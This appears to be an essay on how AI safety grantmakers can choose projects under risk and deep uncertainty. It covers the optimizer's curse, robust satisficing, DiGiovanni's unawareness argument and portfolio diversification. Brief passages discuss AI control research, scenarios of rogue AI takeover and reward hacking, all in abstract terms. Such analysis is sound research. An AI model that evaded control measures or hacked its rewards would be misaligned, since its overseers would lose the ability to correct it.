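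Coaches may gamble too little because losing by 14 points looks better than losing by 30. AI safety funders have a similar incentive, because a grantmaker who can report a useful tool or a modest new law each year can point to results even if the field is far below the required level. But funders don't have a coach's knowledge of the score and the time left, since AI safety has no agreed measurements of μ, T or σ and no agreed date for the deadline.

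### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks the world is very far behind on AI safety. In 2022 he argued that people should still refuse desperate gambles and aim for what he called death with dignity. *MIRI's Death with Dignity but in 80 seconds* explains that he proposed replacing the goal of human survival, which he thought was almost certainly out of reach, with the goal of increasing the log odds of survival. The odds are p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of survival. Going from 1% to 2% roughly doubles the odds, which adds about 1 bit on a base-2 log scale, so people who expect to lose can still measure their progress.

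Log odds rise with p, so a funder who first works out each project's overall effect on p will get the same ranking as before. Averaging the log odds over a project's possible results can change the ranking. If survival has a 1% chance, a project that is certain to raise it to 2% adds about 1 bit, while one with a 2% chance of raising it to 51% adds only about 0.13 bits on average. Yet both leave the world with a 2% chance of survival overall. Measuring progress in bits may help with motivation, but funders shouldn't use it to choose between a safe project and a long shot.

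Yudkowsky's case against desperate plans is mainly about the people who make them. A plan for an unfamiliar and difficult problem usually has many more ways to fail than its inventor has noticed, so Yudkowsky thinks a plan that looks 40% likely to work has practically no chance. Inventors who dismiss objections because "we're all doomed anyway" are likely to miss the harm their plans would do. They may also make one convenient assumption after another. If three independent assumptions each have a 10% chance of being true, all three are true only one time in a thousand, and a plan that relies on them is useless the rest of the time.

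He also thinks failed gambles do damage in the scenarios where humanity could still have survived. If humanity survives, he expects it to be because something went unexpectedly well and people had kept the money, trust and clear judgment to take advantage of it. A group that lies to the public or breaks the law to slow AI down could lose that trust for other groups too.

A world with a 2% chance of survival has little to lose, but a desperate plan can still make its chances worse, even if a careful reviewer has approved it. Suppose that, of 1,000 such plans, 10 would raise the chance of survival from 2% to 20% and the other 990 would reduce it to zero. A reviewer who approves 80% of the good plans and 10% of the bad ones would approve 8 good plans and 99 bad ones, so an approved plan would have about a 7% chance of being good. Carrying one out would lower the chance of survival from 2% to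 about 1.5% on average. To break even, about 10% of the approved plans would have to be good.

These numbers are invented, and with a somewhat better reviewer the gamble would be worth taking. Yudkowsky gives reasons to expect people to be bad reviewers of their own plans, but no record of how often desperate plans have worked. His objection is also weaker against some long shots than others. An unusual theory of alignment that fails will mostly waste its researchers' time, whereas a failed scheme to sabotage AI companies could discredit the whole field. (The unilateralist's curse makes the second kind worse, since only one group has to misjudge it.)

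*Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* proposes a strategy that tries to be as ambitious as a gambler's without being reckless. In the card game Magic: The Gathering, a losing player's "outs" are the cards that could still win the game, and a good player plans around drawing one, even if that is unlikely. The post recommends spending most of one's time looking for real outs in AI safety, such as promising alignment strategies, exceptional researchers, or policies that could buy time. It allows working on one necessary part of a plan even if the other parts probably won't come together, but not carrying out a bad plan for lack of a better one.

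Commenters replied that a card player can list every out, while nobody can do this for AI. Someone who pursues the only out she can see may spoil other outs without noticing. One commenter expected that a hundred people who all played to their own outs would work at cross-purposes. Another thought that plans that do enormous damage are much easier to find than plans that solve the problem, so a few people with destructive plans could outweigh many with good ones. The post's author answered that people drawn to such plans tend to be bad at carrying them out. But a well-funded organisation might be more competent.

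### When ordinary measures may be enough

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, rejected the premise that the world is so far behind. He argued in 2023 that humanity had a better than 10% chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the AI safety field stopped growing and made no surprising discoveries. He thought fairly simple measures, such as training some AIs to find faults in others and testing models intensively for bad behaviour, might be enough to align AI systems with roughly human abilities. Those systems could then help with alignment research and with monitoring more dangerous AI.

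He expected all these measures to have gaps. But a bednet with holes still gives some protection, and many successful human efforts look chaotic up close. He also accepted that good work might not be enough. His optimism relied partly on the models of the time, whose developers used little reinforcement learning (training by reward). He thought using more of it, especially when it rewards only final results, could make alignment harder. Developers have since begun using a great deal of it.

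If Karnofsky is right that the result could easily go either way, ordinary progress is worth much more than if Yudkowsky is right. With σ = 1, a tenth of a unit of extra progress raises the chance of success by 4 percentage points when expected progress is at the required level, and by about 0.6 points when it is 2 units short. In the first case, extra variance doesn't change the chance of success. Their disagreement about the default odds therefore affects what to fund at least as much as any disagreement about how to treat risk.

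### Can one grant change the field's variance?

The threshold model is about the progress of the whole field, but a funder usually decides on one grant at a time. Suppose the field consists of 900 independent projects, each expected to add 1 unit of progress with a standard deviation of 1 unit. Variances of independent projects add up, so the total has an expected value of 900 and a standard deviation of √900, or 30. A funder can add one more project, and each of her options also adds 1 unit on average:

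| Extra project | Rise in the chance of success if the field needs 960 units | Rise if the field needs 840 units |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit for certain | 0.19 percentage points | 0.17 percentage points |
| 10% chance of 10 units | 0.25 percentage points | 0.13 percentage points |
| 1% chance of 100 units | 0.89 percentage points | 0.02 percentage points |

The 10% project increases the field's standard deviation by only about 0.5%, and it is worth roughly as much as the certain unit whether the field is behind or ahead. The 1% project is worth nearly five times as much as the certain unit when the field is behind, and almost nothing when the field is ahead. But to have this effect, it must be able to produce as much progress as 100 ordinary projects and more than close the gap by itself, which few grants could plausibly do.

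The required level, T, is also uncertain, which makes an individual grant's variance less important. In Skinner's formula, the spread of the opponent's score counts as much as the spread of the team's own, and uncertainty about T counts in the same way here. If the combined standard deviation is 300 units instead of 30, and the field expects to fall 600 units short, the 1% project is only about 1.4 times as valuable as the certain unit. Skinner also notes that over many plays, a team should choose the strategy with the best average.

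So a funder has little reason to choose or reject a typical grant for its variance, even if the world is badly behind. She should mostly compare each grant's expected progress, paying particular attention to cases where the rest of the field nearly succeeds, because those are where a little more progress would matter.

A very large funder, by contrast, can make many projects depend on the same premise. Suppose it backs 300 of the 900 projects and switches them all to one approach, so that they do well or badly together. In the extreme case where their results are perfectly correlated, the field's standard deviation rises from 30 to about 301, even though no individual project is riskier. The field's chance of success would rise from 2.3% to about 42% if it needed 960 units, but fall from 97.7% to about 58% if it needed 840.

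## When the odds are guesses

The calculations so far took the probabilities as given. But a grantmaker who writes down a 2% chance of success is guessing, and the right figure could be ten times higher or lower. These errors don't cancel out across a portfolio, because funders choose from many proposals the ones that look best, and a proposal can look best either because it is good or because someone overestimated it.

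### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that choosing the option with the highest estimated value leads to disappointment on average, even if every estimate is unbiased. Suppose three grants are all worth zero, and a funder estimates their values with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will be 0.85 on average, so the funder should expect the chosen grant to fall short by that much. With 30 grants, the expected shortfall is about 2, a figure that *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes from an AI textbook.

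The problem shrinks when one option is much better than the others, because it can then be chosen without being overestimated. If the true values of the three grants are one unit apart, the funder picks the best one 73% of the time and the expected disappointment is 0.54. The original paper gave the expected disappointment as 0.22 because of a mistake in the simulation, which Smith and Winkler fixed in their 2007 correction.

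Rough estimates have the largest errors, so they are the most likely to end up at the top of a ranking for the wrong reason. The remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, which is what the funder would have expected of such a project before studying it. If both the prior and the errors follow normal distributions, the corrected value is:

Corrected value = (m/τ² + e/σ²) / (1/τ² + 1/σ²)

- m is the prior mean, the average value of projects of this kind.
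- τ is the standard deviation of the prior, or how much such projects really differ.
- e is the estimate for this project.
- σ is the standard deviation of the error in that estimate.

Suppose projects are worth 10 units on average, with a standard deviation of 5. A funder estimates that a well-studied grant is worth 12 units, with an error of 2, and that a speculative one is worth 40, with an error of 20:

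- Well-studied grant: (10/25 + 12/4) / (1/25 + 1/4) = 11.7 units.
- Speculative grant: (10/25 + 40/400) / (1/25 + 1/400) = 11.8 units.

The speculative grant looked more than three times as good as the other, but after the correction the two are practically tied. If the speculative grant's error were 21 instead of 20, it would come second. If a few months of research halved the error to 10 and the estimate stayed at 40, the grant's corrected value would rise to 16.

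The correction is for errors in the estimate, so it doesn't penalize a project merely for being likely to fail. If a funder knew from long experience that a certain kind of grant succeeds 10% of the time and prevents 5,000 deaths when it does, the expected value of 500 would need hardly any adjustment. The correction lowers the estimates for long shots more than for other projects only because people usually know less about their odds. For example, the invented theory of alignment led the incident-report bill by 7.8 units to 6.5, but its estimate rested on much worse evidence. If those figures are uncorrected and the average project is worth less than either, even a modest correction would probably put the bill first.

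### Correcting for hits

The normal prior makes very good projects almost impossible. With a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 5, a true value of 40 is six standard deviations above average, so the formula attributes nearly all of the speculative grant's high estimate to error. But the value of projects may be heavy-tailed, as supporters of hits-based giving believe. Suppose that 95% of projects vary as before, while the other 5% have the same average and a standard deviation of 50. An estimate of 40 then has a better chance of being right:

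| Estimate and its error | Corrected value, normal prior | Corrected value, heavy-tailed prior |
|---|---|---|
| 12, error of 2 | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| 40, error of 20 | 11.8 | 12.9 |
| 100, error of 20 | 15.3 | 86.5 |

The heavy tail helps the speculative grant only a little, because an error of 20 can easily make an ordinary project look like a 40. To make an ordinary project look like a 100, the error would have to be more than four times its usual size, so it is more likely that the funder has found one of the rare projects. Even for a funder who believes in hits, a high estimate is therefore good evidence of one only if it is accurate enough to tell a hit from an overrated ordinary project.

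Nobody knows the right prior for AI safety grants. A funder could estimate one from the proposals it receives by using a hierarchical model, which infers how much the projects really differ based on the spread of the estimates and their typical error. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, notes that Smith and Winkler's paper and one from the following year both use this approach. But the funder still needs to know the typical error of its estimates, and AI safety projects rarely produce measured results to check them against.

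The choice of prior can matter more than the estimate. In a 2011 debate about this among charity researchers, David Barry started from a published estimate that treating a parasitic disease cost about $100 per life saved, which he assumed put it in the top 5% of charities. If most charities' costs span a factor of 10,000, the typical charity spends about $4,500 to save a life. If they span a factor of 10, it spends about $260. Barry thought this might be the main disagreement between GiveWell, a charity evaluator that demanded strong evidence, and Giving What We Can, which relied more on published cost-effectiveness figures.

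### Karnofsky on taking estimates literally

Barry was commenting on GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011), by its co-founder Holden Karnofsky. Karnofsky objected to multiplying a few guesses together and funding whatever had the highest product. One of his examples is choosing between a restaurant with three reviews that average 5 stars and one with 200 that average 4.75. Most people would trust the second rating more. The website BeerAdvocate handled the same problem by adding ten imaginary reviews, each with the average score of 3.66, to every beer's real ones. The first restaurant would score 3.97 by that method, and the second 4.70.

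Karnofsky asked Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, to work out the formula for charities, and applied it to Pascal's mugging. Suppose the prior for an action's value has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a stranger claims that giving him money is worth X, with an error of about X. The corrected value is X/(X² + 1), which is about 0.1 for a claim of 10 and 0.001 for a claim of 1,000. Bigger promises are worth less, so the mugger can't make his offer more persuasive by promising more.

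This answer depends on the normal prior. Toby Ord agreed that estimates should be adjusted, but replied that a normal or log-normal prior was wrong for the mugging case. He also pointed out that Karnofsky had shown only that people calculate expected values badly, which doesn't count against maximising a correctly calculated one. Karnofsky claimed, as a practical matter, that funders usually can't do the correct calculation explicitly. He preferred to admit that he was using intuition, since a rough formula that leaves out most of what a person knows can be less accurate than their intuition.

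GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014) describes two ways of making decisions. Sequence thinking means putting every consideration into one model and accepting the result. Cluster thinking means judging a decision from several perspectives, such as a cost-effectiveness model, expert opinion and the record of similar projects, and limiting how much any uncertain one can count.

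Karnofsky compares a charity that vaccinates children with one whose research might make space colonisation more likely. A sequence thinker reduces the space charity's estimate by 95% for speculative inputs, 75% for doubts about the organisation, 80% for expert opinion and 95% for the poor record of similar charities. Together these cuts divide the estimate by 8,000, while the cuts to the vaccine charity's estimate divide it by only 4. The sequence thinker will still choose the space charity if its original estimate was more than 2,000 times as high. A cluster thinker would count the calculation as one uncertain point in favour of the space charity and choose the vaccine charity, because better-supported considerations favour it.

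The main argument for cluster thinking is that one wrong step can invalidate a long chain of reasoning. Karnofsky gives the example of an argument for having one's body frozen after death, which depends on ten propositions, each assigned a probability of 50–80%. If the true probability of one of them is 1 in 100,000, the conclusion is too optimistic by a factor of at least 50,000. Cutting the estimate by 75% or 95% falls far short of correcting this. The value of a theory of alignment can depend on a similar chain: the theory has to be right, it has to apply to the systems companies actually build, it has to arrive in time, and developers have to be persuaded to use it.

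But limiting the weight of uncertain arguments also discards information. In Karnofsky's account, a weak argument that one cause is 100,000 times as good as another gets no more weight than a weak argument that it is 10 times as good. He admits that he at first resisted several ideas because they seemed to rest on naive chains of logic, and later came to consider them extremely important. These included other people's views about the most worrying global catastrophic risks. He therefore recommends sequence thinking for finding and examining ideas, and cluster thinking for making the final choice.

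### How accurate are grantmakers' forecasts?

Funders' own forecasts provide some evidence about the size of their errors. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) covers 2,850 predictions that Open Philanthropy's staff made about grants, such as a 70% chance that a group would have staff in two more European countries by a certain date. By March 2022, the staff had marked 743 of them true or false.

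Forecasts by Open Philanthropy's staff had an average Brier score of 0.217. This score is the average of (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Untrained first-year participants in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting study, scored about 0.21 on different questions. Events that Open Philanthropy's staff gave an average chance of 6% happened 12% of the time. Events they considered at least 90% likely happened slightly more than half the time, but there were only eight of those.

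GiveWell's *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) covers 198 resolved forecasts out of 660 made between 2021 and 2023. Events with an average forecast of 17% happened 25% of the time, and events the researchers considered likely happened somewhat less often than forecast. Both organisations' forecasts were thus a little too extreme, as one would expect if nobody had adjusted them towards an average.

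These results are respectable for forecasts that, at Open Philanthropy, usually took seconds or minutes to make. However, people there chose what to predict and usually scored their own predictions. Almost half the predictions looked no more than two years ahead. The predictions were also about observable events, such as hiring and renewals, whereas no one can observe how much a grant lowered the probability of a catastrophe. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, found it hard to learn much from past forecasts about events at least ten years away, partly because many were too vague to score.

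### Choosing by the worst plausible odds

The correction for the optimizer's curse gives each project a single expected value. Sometimes the evidence seems so thin that any particular number would be arbitrary. A funder could then keep a set of probabilities and check how each option does under all of them.

Someone who is averse to ambiguity prefers known odds to unknown ones, even if the best estimates are the same, and would rather bet on the well-tested coin A than on the mysterious coin B. One way to make this precise is to work out each option's expected value under every set of probabilities that the evidence allows, and then choose the option whose lowest expected value is highest:

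Choose the option a that maximises min E(value of a), with the minimum taken over all the allowed probabilities.

Take the bill and the speculative theory. In the earlier table, a year of study might change the bill's 30% probability of effect by a factor of 1.2 and the theory's 2% by a factor of 10. If the probabilities of harm stay the same, the ranges are:

- Incident-report bill: a 25–36% chance of an effect, so 5.25 to 8 units.
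- Theory of alignment: a 0.2–20% chance of an effect, so 0.6 to 79.8 units.

The rule picks the bill, because 5.25 is more than 0.6. It ignores that the theory could be worth ten times as much as the bill. A milder rule takes a weighted average of the lowest and highest values, and it favors the theory unless the lowest value gets about 94% of the weight. So the choice depends heavily on how pessimistic the funder is.

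As with risk aversion, it also matters whether the funder is worried about the world or about her own contribution. Suppose humanity will survive with a probability of 90% if alignment is easy and 30% if it is hard, and that the chance of its being hard is somewhere between 20% and 80%. One grant adds 3 percentage points to the probability of survival if alignment is easy, and another adds 2 points if it is hard:

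| Grant | Smallest effect it might have | Lowest overall chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| Helps if alignment is easy | 0.6 points | 42.6% |
| Helps if alignment is hard | 0.4 points | 43.6% |

Someone who wants to be sure of contributing something chooses the first grant, but someone who wants the world to be as safe as possible under the worst plausible odds chooses the second, because alignment is probably hard under those odds. Ambiguity aversion can therefore be a reason to choose the grant that is less certain to contribute anything.

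### Good enough in most scenarios

Researchers who advise governments on long-term planning often prefer another rule, which is to choose an option that does well enough across a wide range of plausible scenarios. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) call this rule robust satisficing in *Tough enough?*, a philosophical study of these researchers' methods. The rule is meant for deep uncertainty, in which people can list several possible outcomes but can't rank them by likelihood, or don't know what the possibilities are.

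One of their examples is a RAND study of climate policy, which compared a carbon tax, subsidies for energy-efficient technology, and both together. The researchers simulated the economy under 1,611 combinations of assumptions and looked for a policy with low regret. A policy's regret in a scenario is how much worse it does than the best available policy would have done. Adding subsidies to the tax helped if people had different preferences about technology and either they learned from using it or wider use made it more efficient to supply. The researchers then searched for assumptions that would overturn this result.

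These rules give different answers when applied to the four invented grants. The table below divides each grant's expected effect between the eight scenarios, assuming that harm is equally likely in all of them. For example, the bill is worth 14 units in the four scenarios where it helps and −1 in the other four.

| Option | Expected value | Scenarios worth at least 5 units | Scenarios worth at least 10 units | Value in its worst scenario | Largest regret |
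|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool for testing models | 2.5 | 4 | 0 | −2.0 | 33.8 |
| Speculative theory of alignment | 7.8 | 2 | 2 | −0.2 | 14.2 |
| Bill requiring incident reports | 6.5 | 4 | 4 | −1.0 | 32.8 |
| Campaign for a moratorium | 6.0 | 6 | 0 | −3.0 | 22.8 |
| No grant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 31.8 |

Expected value favours the theory, because its very large benefit in two scenarios makes up for achieving nothing in the other six. Under robust satisficing, doing better than "good enough" doesn't count. This rule favours the moratorium campaign if 5 units is enough, and the bill if 10 units is required. Worst-case reasoning compares options only by their worst scenarios, so it favours making no grant. Minimising the funder's largest regret also favours the theory, because it is the only grant that does really well in the two scenarios where the most is at stake.

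Mogensen and Thorstad raise two difficulties for robust satisficing. Counting scenarios may bring back the probabilities the rule was supposed to avoid. In the table, the moratorium campaign does well enough in six of eight scenarios, but that is impressive only if the six are reasonably likely. An analyst could also change the count by splitting one scenario into three. They suggest this concern may be answerable.

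The other difficulty is explaining why a funder should settle for "good enough" when she could look for the best option that is also robust. One suggested answer is a comparison with approval voting, in which people vote for every candidate they find acceptable and the one with the most votes wins. If each scenario is treated as a voter, the robust option is the one that is acceptable in the most scenarios. This is a reasonable way to stop one extreme scenario from determining the choice, but it is less convincing if that scenario is the catastrophe the funder wants to prevent. She also still has to decide what counts as good enough.

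### DiGiovanni's argument

All these rules assume that the funder has a list of scenarios that covers what matters. DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, argues that we don't have one, and that as a result we can't rank strategies by their overall consequences at all. His conclusion applies to people who want to do the most good impartially, which means counting all the consequences of their actions for everyone, including in the very distant future. In a later summary, DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, breaks the argument down. It has three premises:

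1. To prefer one action to another on impartial grounds, we need to expect that an ideally informed and rational version of ourselves would assign it the higher expected value.
2. If our understanding of the consequences is too coarse, we can't justify any expectation about that verdict.
3. Our understanding is that coarse, because our verdicts depend on arbitrary choices about how to weigh considerations we haven't thought of.

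He gives two main reasons for the third premise. The first is that the possibilities we know about may be a biased sample. People who like to act may think of more reasons why a project would help, while people who are afraid of making mistakes may think of more ways it could go wrong. We don't know which biases are stronger, so we can't correct for them. The second is that the possibilities we know about are vague. "AI takes over", for example, covers futures in which the AI leaves people a share of the universe and futures in which it leaves them nothing.

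DiGiovanni's model uses many assignments of precise probabilities and values to the possible futures wherever choosing just one would be arbitrary. One strategy is better than another only if it has the higher expected value under every assignment. If each has the higher expected value under some assignments, the two are incomparable.

He applies this to AI control, the safety procedures that should work even against an uncooperative model. The possible futures are ones shaped by rogue AI, by relatively benevolent humans, by relatively malevolent humans, or by something else. He invents ranges for how control research changes the probability of each future and for how good each would be, then shows that changing one or two of the numbers can reverse the result:

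| What changes between the two calculations | Value of the research before | Value after |
|---|---|---|
| A future shaped by benevolent humans is worth 0.2 instead of 2.0, while one shaped by rogue AI is worth 0.7 | +0.0058 | −0.0122 |
| The research makes a rogue AI future 0.5 points more likely instead of 0.5 points less likely | +0.0005 | −0.0045 |
| The research makes a rogue AI future 0.2 points less likely in both cases, but most of that probability now goes to other bad futures | +0.0010 | −0.0003 |

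DiGiovanni admits he made the numbers up, and considers this part of his point, since nobody has grounds for much narrower ranges. But some of the three rows are more troubling for AI safety funders than others. In the first, a future shaped by rogue AI has to be better than one shaped by benevolent humans. In the third, the other futures have to be worse than the rogue AI future. A funder who only wants to stop AI from killing or disempowering people doesn't need to compare the long-term value of these futures. For her, the second row matters most, because control research could make a takeover more likely, for instance by making companies complacent.

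### Objections and replies

DiGiovanni's summary started a long discussion. EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026) lists about 30 critiques and responses, most of them from a week in August.

Some critics reject the sets of probabilities. In the comments on *Cluelessness*, a reader argued that a rational person always has a precise probability, which would make any two strategies comparable. If we have no idea whether unforeseen consequences are good or bad, perhaps we should assume they cancel out. DiGiovanni replies that not knowing whether they are good or bad doesn't show that they are exactly balanced. When we discover a new consequence, we should also change our minds about the ones we haven't discovered, which upsets the balance. That is true, but information that upsets the balance also gives us some idea of which way to adjust the estimate.

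*AMA*, a question session with DiGiovanni in July 2026, tested the same issue with an urn of biased coins. For every coin biased towards heads, the urn contains one equally biased towards tails. We don't know which coin we will draw, but the probability of heads is exactly 50% because the possibilities are symmetrical. The questioner (who posted on behalf of Claude) asked why we shouldn't treat unforeseen consequences the same way. DiGiovanni answered that we can have general reasons to think they are asymmetrical, such as biases in how we discover them, even if we can't name any of them. But the questioner pointed out that we can weigh these biases too. If they could change a project's value only a little, a project with a large enough expected benefit would still be the better choice.

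Another questioner asked for a clear historical case in which a new consideration had turned a good project into a bad one. DiGiovanni suggested campaigns against eating beef. People who give it up may eat smaller animals instead, such as chickens, and many more animals may suffer. The questioner had known about this problem for years. He thought people had also long known that warning about AI might attract people to build it. In his view, people had misjudged these risks, and effective altruists had been discovering fewer surprising considerations than they used to. DiGiovanni replied that people had been only vaguely aware of such risks, and had underrated them because they didn't know how the harm would happen.

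This exchange is hard to settle because vague awareness can count as either awareness or unawareness. But for most funders, it matters little whether an earlier mistake came from an unknown risk or a badly estimated one. Either kind gives them a reason to look for ways a project could backfire and to widen their estimates. Showing that they can't compare projects at all would take a further argument.

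Some critics think we can judge actions without foreseeing their consequences in detail. *A challenge to Premise 1 of the unawareness argument* notes that the first premise is about what a better-informed person would conclude, which we might be able to predict indirectly, for example by studying how earlier movements to shape new technologies turned out. In July, a questioner asked DiGiovanni about this kind of theory. DiGiovanni suspected that it wouldn't be enough, because success in predicting the next few years may not carry over to the very distant future, but he found it hard to say without seeing the theory.

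*Unawareness as a computational constraint*, by Ben West, instead treats unawareness as a limit on how much thinking a person can do. If we can bound what we lose by not thinking longer, only ordinary uncertainty remains, and precise probabilities are a natural fit for that.

A more practical response is that we might as well assume the argument is wrong, since it gives us no guidance if it is right. DiGiovanni's answer, as *A case for ignoring unawareness* explains, is that we can have other reasons for acting, such as honesty or compassion, and these should decide if impartial reasons give no guidance. Someone might still work on AI safety to protect her family and the people alive today. The argument weakens that motive much less than it weakens the claim that AI safety does the most good over the whole future.

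### Does any AI safety work pass?

The strictest robustness test requires a project to be better than doing nothing under every set of probabilities that we can't rule out. Probably no AI safety work passes it. Even correcting a known fault in a widely used safety test could do harm, because a company might trust the improved test too much and release a dangerous model. The project fails the robustness test if this harm is larger than the benefit under even one reasonable set of probabilities.

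The result depends on which probabilities go into the set. DiGiovanni said in July that he would start as someone with precise probabilities does, but include every alternative whenever the choice between them seemed arbitrary. Greaves and MacAskill, whose defence of prioritising the long-term future DiGiovanni quotes, think the set should be narrower. They doubt that any reasonable probabilities would make work on AI risk look almost worthless.

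Failing the strict test is also no argument for inaction. Under DiGiovanni's rule, doing nothing is better than a grant only if it has the higher expected value under every set of probabilities, and inaction rarely meets that standard either. He says explicitly that he gives it no special status. A funder who turns down every grant that fails has therefore added a preference for inaction that the test doesn't justify. (Even passing may not settle much. A project can be better than doing nothing under every set of probabilities and still be incomparable with a project that isn't.)

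A funder who reasons from the worst case will favour inaction if they consider only the effects of their own grants, because a grant that nobody makes can't do harm. But if they consider everything that could happen in the world, doing nothing also has a worst case, in which a catastrophe happens that the grant would have prevented.

A moderate test is more useful to a funder choosing between real projects. The funder considers only probabilities that the evidence gives some reason to take seriously, and checks whether the project would still reduce the risk of a catastrophe at the pessimistic end of that range. With the ranges in the earlier table, the bill is still worth 5.25 units, the testing tool 1 unit and the theory 0.6, while the moratorium campaign falls to −1.2. The moratorium fails because it has a 15% chance of doing harm and only weak evidence that it would succeed. The theory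 has the worst evidence of the four, but it passes because even a 0.2% chance of such a large benefit outweighs its small chance of harm.

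## Spreading effort across scenarios

A funder who can afford several grants can pay for both the bill and the theory. People usually recommend this as a form of caution, because varied grants are less likely to all fail. A funder who cares only about expected value also has a reason to spread her money if the first million dollars spent on an approach achieves more than the tenth.

### One budget, two scenarios

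Suppose alignment is easy with a probability of 0.6 and hard with a probability of 0.4. One kind of research helps only if alignment is easy, and another kind helps only if it is hard. Spending the whole budget on the right kind would reduce the risk by one unit. Returns diminish in line with a square root, so a quarter of the budget achieves half a unit. If the funder spends a share x on research for the easy scenario, the expected reduction in risk is:

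0.6√x + 0.4√(1 − x)

Putting everything into the likelier scenario is worth 0.60. Moving just 1% of the budget to the other kind of research loses about 0.003 units and gains 0.04. The funder should keep moving money until an extra dollar would do equally well on either side:

0.6/(2√x) = 0.4/(2√(1 − x))

This gives x/(1 − x) = (0.6/0.4)² = 2.25, so the best split is 69% to 31%. That split is worth 0.72, a fifth more than putting everything into the likelier scenario. The calculation doesn't include any aversion to risk.

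The funder doesn't need to know the probabilities exactly. An even split, or anything close to it, is worth about 0.71. If she has the probabilities backwards, and alignment has a 0.6 chance of being hard, her 69–31 split is still worth 0.67, while putting everything into the easy scenario would be worth only 0.40.

She does need to consider how much the research could achieve in each scenario. If alignment is easy, a catastrophe may be unlikely whatever she does, so her research has less risk to remove. If the whole budget could remove two units of risk in the hard scenario and one in the easy scenario, the best split would be 36% of the budget for the easy scenario and 64% for the hard one, even though the easy scenario is more likely.

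### When concentrating is better

The result depends on how quickly returns diminish:

| Effect of spending a share x | Best share for the easy scenario | Value of the best split | Value of an even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| √x (diminishing) | 69% | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| x to the power 0.8 (slowly diminishing) | 88% | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| x (constant) | 100% | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| x² (increasing) | 100% | 0.60 | 0.25 |

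Alignment researchers have argued publicly about which of these patterns fits their field. Supporters of diversification argued, as investors do, that a community that puts all its effort into the option with the highest expected value fails completely if that option fails. They pointed out that AI safety had long devoted a large share of its effort to reinforcement learning, while the rest of the AI field was making more progress with other kinds of deep learning.

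The reply was that investors diversify to reduce variance, even if it lowers their average return. Someone who wants to minimise the probability of a catastrophe has no reason to make that trade, so the question is whether returns diminish as more people join an area. Research is very hard for someone working alone in a new area, so the first few colleagues may make everyone more productive. Returns should diminish eventually, but AI safety was so small compared with machine learning as a whole that it might not have reached that point. Alignment research might also be useless until it is fully mature, in which case everyone should work on the approach most likely to be needed. According to the reply, a varied portfolio was still probably right, because people learn which approaches are promising by trying several.

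Developers now use a great deal of reinforcement learning to train language models, so the early work may have been better timed than it looked. This suggests that it is hard to tell from a few years' results whether a field concentrated on the wrong thing.

An approach can also have increasing returns at first and diminishing returns later. The best choice then depends on the size of the budget. Suppose each kind of research achieves nothing with less than $60 million, and everything it can with that much. A funder with $100 million should pay for only one kind, and has a 60% chance of choosing the right one. With $120 million, she can pay for both.

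Sometimes two kinds of work are useful only together. For example, a developer might need both a method for aligning a model and a test that shows whether the method worked. A funder should then pay for both, even if she is certain which scenario she is in.

### Mapping the scenarios

To spread money across scenarios, a funder first needs a list of them. Krakovna (2017), in *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research*, sorted research by its assumptions on questions such as how closely future AI would resemble existing systems, whether developers should specify what they want directly or have an AI learn it from data, and whether advanced AI would be a single agent or many separately trained parts. She thought a line of research was worthwhile if it helped cover the range of reasonable assumptions. For example, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's work was controversial, but it relied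 on a combination of assumptions that no other group was exploring.

Researchers have since filled some of the gaps she identified. She wanted more experiments on reward hacking, in which an AI earns its reward without doing what its developers intended, and researchers now often test leading models for it. She also suggested safety work on less popular learning algorithms, such as evolution strategies. That looks less urgent now that the leading models all come from a similar training process, though nobody could have been sure in 2017 that they would.

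Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) instead sorted the possibilities by how hard it would be to make advanced AI safe:

- Optimistic: existing techniques are already largely sufficient, and the main dangers are misuse and disruption to society.
- Intermediate: a catastrophe is plausible, but enough scientific and engineering work can prevent it.
- Pessimistic: nobody can control a system much more capable than people, so nobody should build one.

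Anthropic planned to develop better ways of making AI safe and better ways of checking whether it is safe. In an intermediate scenario, both would help to prevent a catastrophe. In a pessimistic one, the safety techniques would fail, and the checks would provide evidence to persuade the world to stop. The same research can therefore be useful in several scenarios, a possibility that the two-scenario example excluded for simplicity. Anthropic also warned that the most pessimistic scenarios might look optimistic until very powerful systems exist, so a funder who waits to find out which scenario she is in may wait too long.

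*Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* divides the range more finely, expanding on a scale by Anthropic's Chris Olah. Each level describes what would be enough to align an AI that could transform the world. At level 1, AI turns out well almost by default. At level 2, training on human ratings is enough. Levels 4 to 6 require new ways to supervise AI that people can't supervise unaided, including by examining its internal workings. Level 8 requires a theory developed in advance, because experiments would be useless or too dangerous. At level 10, alignment is impossible. When GPT-4 was a leading model, developers were using techniques from levels 2 and 3, and researchers were putting substantial effort into levels 4 to 6.

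Work aimed at an easy level can do harm if alignment turns out to be hard, because it may make a dangerous model more useful and hide its faults. The post raises this as a problem for any portfolio. In the two-scenario example, suppose research for the easy scenario does half as much harm when alignment is hard as it does good when alignment is easy. The best split then moves from 69–31 to 50–50, and its value falls from 0.72 to 0.57. Olah advised supporting any method beyond the current margin of safety research that would reduce the risk in some scenarios and that nobody would otherwise work on.

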